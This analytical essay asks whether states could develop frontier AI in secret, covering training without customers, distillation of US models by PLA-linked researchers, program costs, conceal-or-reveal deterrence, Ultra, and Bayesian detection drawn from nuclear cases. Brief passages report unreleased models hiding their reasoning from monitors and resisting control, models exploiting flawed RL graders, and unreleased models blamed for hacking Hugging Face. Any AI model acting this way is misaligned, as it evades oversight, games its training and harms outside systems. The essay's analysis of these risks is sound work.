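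Some developers also train directly on what users do. In September 2025 the company behind the code editor Cursor described how it kept retraining the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, rewarding suggestions that users accepted. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. The model was handling more than 400 million requests a day, whereas a hidden program whose 500 staff each judged 400 suggestions a day would collect 200,000 judgments.

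A developer can also learn that its tests are misleading when customers leave. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's revenue growth over the third quarter of 2026 at "only" 45 percent. He attributes the slowdown partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, but notes that business may also be seasonal. The staff of a secret institute can't switch to a competitor, and they may be reluctant to tell a general that the public model is better.

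### Progress without customers

Much recent progress comes from *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that needs no users. A model tries a task many times, and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed. Software can do the grading when the task is to write a program that passes certain tests or a proof that can be checked automatically. A state can generate such tasks in secret as easily as a company can.

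Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 give some idea of how much reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) compares it with *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) relays the comparison. Pretraining is usually measured by its *loss*, which falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning was the main difference between o1 and o3 and the other two models, so it probably explains most of the gap in scores. However, OpenAI already had a huge number of users when it trained o1 and o3, and what it had learned from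 those users may have influenced its choice of training tasks.

Reinforcement learning also goes wrong in ways that outsiders might help to catch. If a grader has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and Kaplan reports evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents. A secret program that relied on reinforcement learning would have fewer people looking for the resulting problems.

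Pretraining progress doesn't depend on customers in any obvious way either. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. A secret laboratory could make the same kind of measurements. But these measurements don't show how much of OpenAI's acceleration came from better ideas, more chips or money from sales.

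Staff can best replace customers as a source of feedback when the model is used for AI research, because researchers know what a good result looks like and quickly notice when the model wastes their time. As an early sign of such use, Stix and colleagues cite Google's 2024 statement that AI was generating more than a quarter of its new code. A program that wanted a model for diplomats or logistics officers could borrow some of them as testers, but each would be another person who knew the secret.

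The strongest evidence that AI can progress without public release is that companies already have better models than they sell. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24, 2026) that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The report draws on more than two dozen sources, who said the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or to stop training new ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open for more than 150 years.

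Ten days later, the companies' own charts supported the claim about a gap. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased models on Anthropic's chart, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had already put an unreleased OpenAI model on a similar chart, and acknowledged that publishing these measurements shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

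These models show that a developer can make large advances between releases, but not that a program with no releases would keep up, because Anthropic and OpenAI were selling other models the whole time. Customers' money paid for the chips, and the engineers who built the new systems had spent years fixing customers' complaints. A developer that withholds one model for three months before replacing it also misses much less feedback than one that has never released a model.

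Mills's sources also said that the unreleased models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A state laboratory would face the same problem, and independent researchers could not study its models.

### Borrowing from everyone else

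A program that releases nothing can still download an open-weight model and continue training it on an isolated network, where the original developer cannot see the work. In an early example, reported in Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), institutions linked to the PLA built a tool for possible military use on Meta's open model Llama. Starting from such a model saves a program most of the cost of pretraining, and the download looks like thousands of others.

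A secret project can read published papers as easily as an open one can. How much the papers help depends on how much of its progress the field publishes. In the earlier catch-up calculation, that share mattered more than the number of hidden chips.

Distillation lets a program learn from models whose weights are not public. The program sends questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. If the answers include reasoning steps, its model can learn to imitate those too. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that researchers linked to the PLA use distillation widely, based on a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Cheung, of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, had analyzed more than 60 of the papers, and Reuters checked them and found about two dozen more cases.

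One of these papers shows how a military unit can use a foreign model without giving it to soldiers. Researchers from PLA Unit 96941 considered outside models unsuitable for classified work, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of computer code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. The paper reports that the Chinese model's summaries were about as accurate, complete and concise as GPT-3.5's. A university with ties to the arms industry also used an American model, Claude 3 Haiku, to make training data for a system that monitors social media. The National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image model so that drones could analyze video without a link to base. This was mainly a way to fit the model onto small hardware, and is not evidence of copying from an American company.

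All these examples are narrow, and Reuters reports that a distilled model inherits only selected capabilities and remains weaker than the model it was distilled from. A program that depends on distillation therefore stays behind the best public models. If the companies decided to keep their best models internal, as some of their staff suggest, the program would also have no new models to distill. A developer can see the questions sent to its service, so large-scale distillation may attract attention that a download would not. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models, though Moonshot has denied that it built its Kimi K3 this way.

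Analysts in Washington learned from the papers which institutions were interested in American models and what they used them for. Cheung estimates that papers appear one to two years after the work, so those from 2024 to 2026 describe experiments on the models of 2023 and 2024. They show the minimum the PLA can do now. They also leave it unclear who does the work. Reuters describes Unit 96941 as an intelligence and cyberwarfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles.

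A hidden program would presumably forbid its staff to publish such papers. The PLA has already considered the opposite risk, that someone might distill its own models. In January 2026, researchers at its Army Engineering University proposed ways to mask what a model's answers reveal about it, which would be unnecessary for a model that never answers outsiders.

### What a state would have to pay

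Anthropic's filing shows that sales have covered most of what the company has spent. According to Mowshowitz, it has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that this came from revaluing notes as the stock went up. A secret program would have no sales to offset its yearly costs.

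Based on Anthropic's finances, that cost might be roughly $30 billion a year. The company's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and adjusted operating margin of 11 percent imply costs of about $15 billion for the quarter, or $60 billion a year. If half of that goes on serving customers, roughly the share of computing power OpenAI used for this in 2025, a state would have to spend $30 billion a year to match the rest. The true figure may be higher because the adjusted margin leaves out some expenses.

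The United States spent about $106 billion on intelligence in fiscal year 2024. It publishes that total but keeps most of the breakdown secret. A program costing $30 billion would take more than a quarter of the budget, and the legislators who approve it would want to know why other agencies had lost so much. The Manhattan Project took a little under 1 percent of military spending, and the same share today would be about $9 billion a year.

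China's government could probably hide more spending. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China was spending 40 to 90 percent more on defense than its published budget of about $230 billion. That range spans about $115 billion a year, more than three times what the data center in Abilene cost to build. China could fund an AI program within that range without making the estimate look wrong. The program would still need chips and electricity, which outsiders can look for in other ways.

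A state that doesn't try to copy a whole company could spend far less. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far less. A three-month run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100e, a tenth as many as the larger run in the earlier examples. They would fit into three or four sites of 10,000 each. At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, the hardware and buildings would come to around $1.4 billion.

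This makes secrecy look much more affordable, but a developer has to pay for many experiments before it knows which training run to do. OpenAI used about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025, far more than any single Anthropic run would need. McCandlish's figure is closest to the cost for a program that gets its methods from someone else.

Keeping up year after year is harder to budget for. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts Anthropic's future commitments at $441 billion, while Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion for computing power alone. Spread evenly over eight years, as an illustration, these totals would come to between $55 billion and $100 billion a year. Investors accept such sums because they expect sales to grow, but a finance ministry funding an unreleased model has no sales figures and must rely on the program's own account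 of what the money is buying.

Private investors sometimes fund AI companies that have no product. Safe Superintelligence, which a former chief scientist of OpenAI co-founded in 2024, raised $3 billion this way in its first year. That would pay for a training run of 10^26 operations and a good deal of research, but it is about 2 percent of what Anthropic has raised.

The cheapest arrangement for the state is to have a company keep one model secret while selling others, because the company can pay for the secret model with revenue from the public ones. This also preserves most of the feedback. The state gives up only the sales and complaints that the secret model would have brought in, though this loss grows as more of the company's best work goes to the government.

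### Conceal or reveal

Deterrence depends on what a rival believes, so a weapon the rival has never heard of will not deter it, however good the weapon is. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the term *clandestine capabilities* for military capabilities that lose their value when the enemy learns of them. For example, a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may stop working once the enemy learns of it and can fix the flaw, whereas a tank still works after the enemy has seen it.

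A state with such a capability has three main choices. It can keep the capability secret, but then it deters nobody. It can announce the capability without proof, but the rival may think it is bluffing. Or it can demonstrate the capability, which the rival will believe, but the demonstration may show the rival what to fix. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, who took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability.

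Most earlier scholars thought that states rarely have a reason to reveal secret military capabilities. But in *Conceal or Reveal* (winter 2019–20), Green and Long expect that in long peacetime rivalries, a state will be more willing to reveal a capability if it could replace what it loses and the rival would struggle to respond. For example, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released recordings of the pilots' radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their communications. Around the same time, according to East German intelligence, the United States was developing CANOPY WING, a way to interfere with Soviet military command. It kept CANOPY WING secret because the Soviets could apparently have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily.

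By this reasoning, a state should hide an AI system that can break one particular encryption standard, because the system would be hard to replace and the rival could switch to another standard if it learned of the system. A model that finds software flaws is better to demonstrate, because the rival will repair any flaw the state reveals, but the model can find more.

A state might also demonstrate an AI system's power without showing how it works. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviets know that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false details about the technology. As of 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft. With AI, a government could publish a proof of a famous mathematical conjecture, which others could check in full without learning anything about the model's weights or training. The Riemann proof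 showed that Anthropic had a remarkable unreleased model. It did not show what that model could do to an air defense network, so a rival might be impressed by the proof and still doubt that the model was a military threat.

Revealing an AI system carries two risks that Green and Long's tests don't fully capture. First, a rival that learns such a system is possible may build its own, much as Stalin put enormous resources into the bomb only after Hiroshima. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) raised the spread of technology as an issue in a published exchange with Green and Long. Second, under MAIM, a rival sabotages an AI project before it is finished, so a state that shows an early success may invite the attack it hoped to deter.

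A government can demonstrate a system privately to the rival's leaders, or rely on their suspicion that it exists. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but other governments assume it does and plan accordingly, because leaks over the decades have made the weapons credible. An AI program kept completely secret would create no such suspicion.

Secrecy can also keep a state from using its weapon well. Only a few people know about the most protected American programs, and commanders who don't know what a capability does can't include it in their plans. Green and Long write that such a capability may appear in war games only as "magic pixie dust" that the players are told to trust. This would badly hamper an AI system for planning operations, which needs detailed information from commanders who aren't supposed to know about it.

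### Ultra

The best example of a secret capability that was useful without deterring anyone is Ultra, the British name for intelligence from high-level German ciphers during the Second World War. Polish mathematicians first broke the Enigma cipher machine in the 1930s and shared their work with Britain and France in 1939. By early 1945, about 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking center, and its outstations. Ultra helped convoys avoid submarines, guided attacks on supplies for the German army in North Africa, and let the Allies check before the Normandy landings whether Germany believed their deceptions.

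Green and Long's tests correctly predict that Britain would hide its codebreaking. Britain had no other source as good, and Germany could have changed its machines and procedures if it had found out. Britain was also already at war, so it lost no deterrence by keeping quiet. To disguise the source, commanders often sent an aircraft to "discover" a convoy whose route they already knew, and attacked only afterward. This took time and meant missing some opportunities, but it let Britain use the secret hundreds of times without revealing it.

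Despite the cover, Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, repeatedly suspected that the Allies were reading his messages. Investigators assured him that Enigma was secure. In February 1942 his Atlantic submarines nevertheless began using a version of the machine with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park couldn't read their traffic for about ten months. Shipping losses were very heavy that year, though partly because the submarines had found easy targets off the American coast. A modest precaution removed much of the Allies' advantage for most of a year, even though Germany hadn't discovered the secret.

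Ultra stayed out of public view until 1974, when a former intelligence officer, F. W. Winterbotham, published *The Ultra Secret*. Books in Polish and French had already told parts of the story but drew little notice in Britain. At the lower of Grimes's two leak rates, 9,000 people would have had about a 65 percent chance of exposing the secret in the 29 years after the war, and at the higher rate exposure would have been almost certain. One success can't establish a rate, but this one suggests that the higher rate is too high for people who are proud of what they did. The Soviets, however, had known about Ultra since the war. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943, gave them decrypted German messages.

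Britain had also lost intelligence by revealing its code-breaking. In 1927 ministers read out decrypted Soviet telegrams to justify breaking off relations with the Soviet Union. Moscow then changed to one-time pads, which encrypt each message with a fresh random key and are unbreakable if the sender never reuses a key, and Britain lost access to Soviet diplomatic traffic. Under Green and Long's tests, Britain should not have disclosed the telegrams, because the source was hard to replace and the countermeasure was simple.

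The lesson for AI depends on whether a state can disguise what its system contributes. A state can easily credit intelligence to a spy or a lucky patrol, and a battle plan to a talented officer, so a hidden model that produces either could shape a war as Ultra did. A cyberattack is harder to disguise because it leaves code for the victim to study, and its scale or speed could suggest that no human team was behind it. AI systems might also expose themselves by accident. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which made news around the world.

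Ultra could not have prevented the war, because Germany didn't know about it. Historians disagree about how much it shortened the fighting. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, thought it did so by at least two years. A state that wants to win a war it expects, or to spy on a rival in peacetime, may therefore lose little by hiding its best AI. If it mainly wants to deter an attack, it has to let potential attackers know about the AI.

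### Experiments with and without customers

A leading company could measure the value of user feedback fairly directly by giving two teams the same pretrained model and equal computing power to finish training it. One team could use everything the company has learned from customers. The other would get only public data, automatically graded tasks, and the reactions of a few hundred vetted staff. This second team should consist of people who haven't worked with the company's customer feedback, since they would otherwise apply what they had learned from it. Evaluators would then test both models on tasks that neither team had seen, including military and intelligence work.

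If the second model were only a few months behind the first, a hidden program would lose little by having no customers. The teams should repeat the exercise over several generations of models, because small disadvantages may accumulate. The companies could also publish, from their existing records, how many of the serious faults in each model their own testers found before release and how many only outsiders found. A hidden program would presumably fail to find most of the second group.

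The companies' internal models may soon provide another test. Kaplan wants developers to track overall capability, the ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. If a company kept one line of models internal for two years and published these measurements, outsiders could see whether progress slowed. The test would still understate how much full secrecy slows progress, because the company's other products would keep bringing in money and experience.

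Historians could test the claims about deterrence and use by listing declassified military capabilities, including ones that failed early, and recording when a state first used each one, when the rival learned of it, and how long the rival took to respond. War games could add evidence about AI in particular. The opposing players would hear nothing about a secret AI system in some games, hear an unproven claim about it in others, and see a demonstration in the rest. If the claim changed their plans almost as much as the demonstration did, a state could get much of the deterrence without revealing how its system works.

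## How observers get from scattered signs to a finding

A hidden program that releases nothing still leaves traces, such as an unexplained chip order, a new substation or a researcher who drops out of sight. Such a trace, called a *residual signal*, leads to a detection only if somebody notices it, ties it to a secret program when most such signs have innocent causes, and persuades the people who can act. Each of these steps has failed before. Security officers at Los Alamos never noticed that Fuchs was a spy. Western governments noticed the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk but couldn't rule out contaminated meat. Beria received a genuine British report on the atomic bomb in 1941 and suspected a trap.

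### Adding up weak signs

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine signs that prove little individually. Analysts start with a *prior*, their probability before the new evidence arrives, and write it as odds. They then multiply by the sign's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often the sign would turn up if the program existed than if it did not:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

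The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose analysts think there is a 5 percent chance that a country has a hidden program, or odds of 1 to 19. They then learn three things.

| What the analysts learn | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Several experts on training across distant sites resign and name no new employer | 3 | 14% |
| A trading firm that nobody has heard of buys thousands of chips | 4 | 39% |
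| A weather institute orders a far bigger grid connection than it needs | 2 | 56% |

The ratios multiply to 24, so the odds become 24 to 19, or about 56 percent. This result depends heavily on the prior. An analyst who started at 1 percent would reach about 20 percent from the same three signs, and one who started at 20 percent would reach about 86 percent. Two honest analysts can therefore read the same file and disagree about whether to alert the president.

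Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent. If all three stories came from one émigré and have a combined ratio of 4, the probability rises only to about 17 percent. Intelligence services easily mistake one source for several, because an émigré can talk to several services and each may pass the story on without naming its source.

Finding nothing is also evidence. If a search has a 70 percent chance of detecting a real program, finding nothing multiplies the odds that one exists by 0.3, which lowers a 5 percent probability to about 1.6 percent. But the 70 percent is an estimate, and it could be far too high if the state is actively hiding the program. If the true chance was 20 percent, the empty search lowers the probability only to about 4 percent.

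AI may make the signs weaker evidence. Mulligan expects it to flood analysts with disinformation and noise. If a sign is four times as common in countries that have a program as in countries that don't, forgeries that double how often it appears in countries without one would reduce that ratio from 4 to about 2.

### The military complex outside Beijing

A collection of signs can easily seem like stronger evidence than it is, as a claim about a real place shows. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that a huge complex under construction near Beijing could conceal a data center for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and presents the idea as a personal opinion.

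The factual basis is a Financial Times report, which Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon* dates to January 30, 2025. El Cronista's *China está construyendo un complejo militar*, a Spanish version of the report, describes the evidence. Satellite images showed a site of about 1,500 acres, 30 kilometers southwest of Beijing, where crews had dug deep holes. Work had begun in mid-2024 and was continuing at full pace, although most large property projects in China had stalled. The site had signs forbidding entry and a checkpoint at the back, but no visible soldiers. A shopkeeper called it a military area. The newspaper also found nothing about the site on the Chinese internet, which it considered significant because a commercial development would have left some mention.

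Observers have to infer what the holes are for. American intelligence believes they will hold a wartime command center with bunkers for China's leaders. Asia Times reports that analysts think the bunkers are meant to withstand American bunker-busting bombs. Renny Babiarz, a former imagery analyst for the US government, was more careful, saying he saw signs of "several possible underground facilities linked via possible underground passageways" (Newsmax's *US Intel*, 2025). Some experts doubted that the ground there was suitable for bunkers.

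The AI program Webster describes is a further inference on top of these. The complex has room for a very large data center, its stated purpose explains the guards, and a nearby lake could supply cooling and partly mask the heat. Webster also argues that one big site would train models more efficiently than several distant ones. These points show only that the site would suit a hidden program, and Webster concedes that a preliminary, non-specialist look found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing.

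The size comparison is also misleading. Webster compares the complex's 1,500 acres with about 92 acres for Meta's planned campus in Louisiana, but 92 acres is roughly the floor space Meta announced (4 million square feet). The land Meta bought covers about 2,250 acres, so its site is the larger one.

A command bunker with no AI in it would produce the same digging, guards and silence, so these signs have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The prior for any one site is also low. If there is a 5 percent chance that China has a hidden program, and it could be in any of twenty equally likely places, the prior for each place is 0.25 percent. Even a generous likelihood ratio of 2 would raise that only to about 0.5 percent. The articles about the complex should count as one piece of evidence because they all trace back to the Financial Times.

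Webster adds that the Communist Party would try to conceal any evidence. That's true, but it means a lack of evidence can't count much against the claim either. Better signs would be things a command bunker doesn't need, such as a power line carrying several hundred megawatts. If chips were releasing that much heat into a lake, at least part of the lake would probably stay free of ice through a Beijing winter, which anyone with satellite pictures could check.

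### What gave away Iraq, Iran and Syria

Nuclear programs are a better test of detection than rumors about AI, because in several cases inspectors later gained access and learned whose assessments had been right.

Iraq began trying to enrich uranium in secret soon after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the country's main nuclear center, checked the material Iraq had declared, and reported nothing wrong. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air war started in January 1991, but inspectors eventually counted more than twenty.

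After the war, an Iraqi defector gave the Americans the decisive tip when he told them about *calutrons*, the electromagnetic machines that Oak Ridge had used to enrich uranium in 1945. Western analysts had assumed nobody would use them anymore. In June 1991 inspectors photographed calutron parts on trucks leaving a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Discovering the program took about ten years, and it probably would have taken longer if Iraq hadn't lost the war and had to let inspectors in.

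Iran's centrifuge program began in 1985 and stayed out of public view for seventeen years. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which the group thought would make reactor fuel. In December, analysts at a Washington institute worked out from satellite images that it was an enrichment plant. American intelligence had reportedly known about the site already. Iran denied having enriched any uranium. But in 2003 the IAEA wiped surfaces at a workshop in Tehran and found particles of enriched uranium, even though Iran had renovated the building first.

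The second Iranian plant, Fordow, lies inside a mountain near Qom. The United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, a few days after Iran had told the IAEA that it was building a new plant. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years. Iran says it started construction there in 2007, but the IAEA saw activity on satellite images from as early as 2002. Discovery therefore took between a few months and several years. The plant did not begin enriching until the end of 2011.

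In about 2001, workers began building a reactor at Al Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. They added thin outer walls and a false roof to hide its shape. By 2006, American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but couldn't say what it was. In the spring of 2007, Israel gave them photographs from inside, reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer, which showed a reactor very like North Korea's at Yongbyon. Identifying it had taken about six years from the start of construction, including at least one after analysts had noticed the building. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor that September, shortly before it could have started up.

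Satellites helped in each country, but analysts could seldom tell what the images showed until they had information from a person or a stolen file. A hidden AI program would be even harder to confirm. A photograph from inside Al Kibar showed a reactor core, which has few other uses, whereas one from inside a secret data center would show rows of servers. To prove what the servers were doing, an informant would have to bring training logs, internal reports or the model itself.

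### The program that was not there

In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely because they believed it still had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The Butler review, a British inquiry that reported in July 2004, examined how the intelligence had gone wrong.

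Much of the British case came from a handful of human sources. The review found that one of the main ones had passed on gossip about subjects he didn't know well. Another relied on a subsource whose reports were open to doubt, and the intelligence service had withdrawn the reports of a third. The two who remained reliable had given less alarming accounts than the others. Reports about mobile biological weapons laboratories came through German intelligence from an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made them up. Officials treated a few weak and partly dependent sources as many good ones. In the invented example, that is the difference between 56 percent and 17 percent.

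According to the Butler review, analysts had also overreacted to their earlier failure. Having missed so much in Iraq before 1991, they leaned toward the worst case. Raising their prior was reasonable, since the Iraqi government had lied for a decade, but they should have lowered it when the evidence changed. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections by the following March without finding any forbidden stockpile. The review expressed surprise that neither the intelligence agencies nor ministers formally reassessed the intelligence as these results came in.

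False alarms can be as dangerous as misses. The United States hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because it feared a German one, though Germany had decided not to build it. A government that concluded at 56 percent probability that its rival had a secret decisive system would be wrong in 44 cases out of 100. In those cases, it might start its own crash program or sabotage a data center that only runs chatbots.

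### The programs nobody found

These cases make detection look better than it is, because they exclude programs that nobody found. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. Foreign governments had suspected a weapons program since the 1970s, but the public learned the number of bombs only in 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced it. If he had said nothing, there might be no public record of the bombs.

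The same bias affects estimates of how long discovery takes. Suppose every hidden program has a 5 percent chance of discovery each year, so that finding one takes twenty years on average. A historian who looks back fifteen years after a group of programs began would know of slightly more than half. Those would have taken only about seven years to find on average, because the slow cases would still be secret. The ten years for Iraq and six for Al Kibar may understate the usual time to discovery for the same reason.

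False alarms are easier to identify when someone invades the country and searches it. Most suspicions fade without anyone disproving them, so the historical record doesn't give a reliable false-alarm rate.

### Late findings and evidence nobody can show

Intelligence on Al Kibar succeeded because the photographs arrived before the reactor was running. After that, bombing it could have spread radioactive material along the Euphrates. Observers of a hidden AI program face a similar deadline, since a rival can stop a training run but can't easily destroy a finished model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive, so copies could be stored in several places before an attack.

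A new data center takes about two years to build, and the training run in the earlier examples takes another three months. If analysts notice the site after a year and need another year to rule out an ordinary cloud company, leaders have three months to decide before the run ends. Israel took around half a year to go from photographs to an air strike. If the state uses chips in a data center it already has, there is no construction to notice, and the only warning time is the three months of the run.

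Observers would have more time if a hidden project took a decade or more, the figure Astral Codex Ten cites for one under *Plan A*. Finding it as quickly as Al Kibar was found would then be soon enough, but taking fifteen years, as with Biopreparat, might be too slow.

Even a timely finding may be hard to use. In his memoir, George W. Bush recalls that his analysts had high confidence that Al Kibar held a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because they couldn't find the plants that would turn its plutonium into a bomb. He told Israel's prime minister that he couldn't justify an attack on that basis. Israel needed less certainty and bombed the site, but didn't publicly acknowledge the strike until 2018. The American government kept the photographs secret for seven months afterward.

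Governments often can't publish everything they know, because doing so may reveal a spy or a way into a network. Public evidence isn't necessarily more reliable. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, played intercepted conversations and showed satellite images to the UN Security Council, and the conclusions he drew from them were wrong.

The standard of proof also affects how large a secret program can be. The AI Futures Project's estimate of how much computing power China could divert, quoted under *Additional research for Plan A*, covers only diversions that leave the United States without "unambiguous evidence of violation." A smaller diversion might still arouse strong suspicion. If the United States were willing to respond to suspicion alone, for instance by demanding an inspection, China could safely hide less, and it would also face more false accusations.

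### How informants, records and inspections would change the odds

A protected channel for whistleblowers would help mainly by producing stronger evidence. An anonymous message might have a likelihood ratio of 4, like the émigré's story, and raise the probability of a hidden program from 5 percent to 17 percent. Authentic training logs from a researcher might have a ratio of 50 and raise the same 5 percent to about 72 percent. Silence would be much weaker evidence. If such a channel would bring out a witness from three in ten hidden programs, hearing nothing would lower the probability only from 5 percent to 3.6 percent.

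*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher co-wrote, relies on whistleblowers partly because governments may be unable to see inside a rival's military sites. It also discusses paying them, but notes that countries may see this as paying their citizens to defect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programs as nearly ready for use, but says their effectiveness is unclear and depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

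That proposal combines six "largely independent" layers of checks. Three concern hardware: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The hardware checks still need much research, so for now inspectors would have to rely mostly on the human ones, which may be less independent than they look. Suppose each human check had a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret program. If the checks were independent and all three found nothing, a 5 percent probability that the program exists would fall to 1.8 percent. But staff loyal enough not to blow the whistle will probably also lie in interviews and refuse to spy. In the worst case, the three checks always succeed or fail together, and the probability falls only to 3.6 percent.

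The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for interviews by letting inspectors question staff. Scher suggests adding lie detectors, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. A weak test could still help inspectors decide where to look next, provided nobody treats the result as proof. Scher also proposes testing declared companies' models for unexplained jumps in capability, which might mean that a secret project is passing its discoveries to a public one.

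Chip records would do more to improve investigators' initial estimate of whether a secret program exists. At present, a large purchase of chips has many possible explanations. If every new chip had a serial number and a registered location, a missing batch would be a strong sign of a secret program, and a complete account would be real evidence that no large new one existed. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that, with reliable tracking of new chips, investigators would have to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement begins. The paper predicts that this search for existing chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous AI comes to need fewer of them. Programs with fewer chips can also use smaller sites, which are harder to recognize and employ fewer potential informants.

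Inspections have the best detection figures of any source of evidence, but those figures are easy to misuse. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) takes the IAEA's target of about 90 percent for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material and infers that inspectors would miss about 10 percent of undeclared enrichment. If observers initially put the chance of hidden activity at 5 percent, an inspection with that detection rate that found nothing would lower it to about 0.5 percent. But the IAEA set its target for material that a state has declared and inspectors can count, and Iraq never declared its calutrons. Inspectors might well reach 90 percent for registered chips and do far worse for chips in a factory basement that nobody has told them about.

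For places like that, an agreement would need inspections on demand. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets any member request one at short notice, at any site in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever requested one. Doing so means publicly accusing another government, and a country that is only 56 percent sure may prefer to keep watching.
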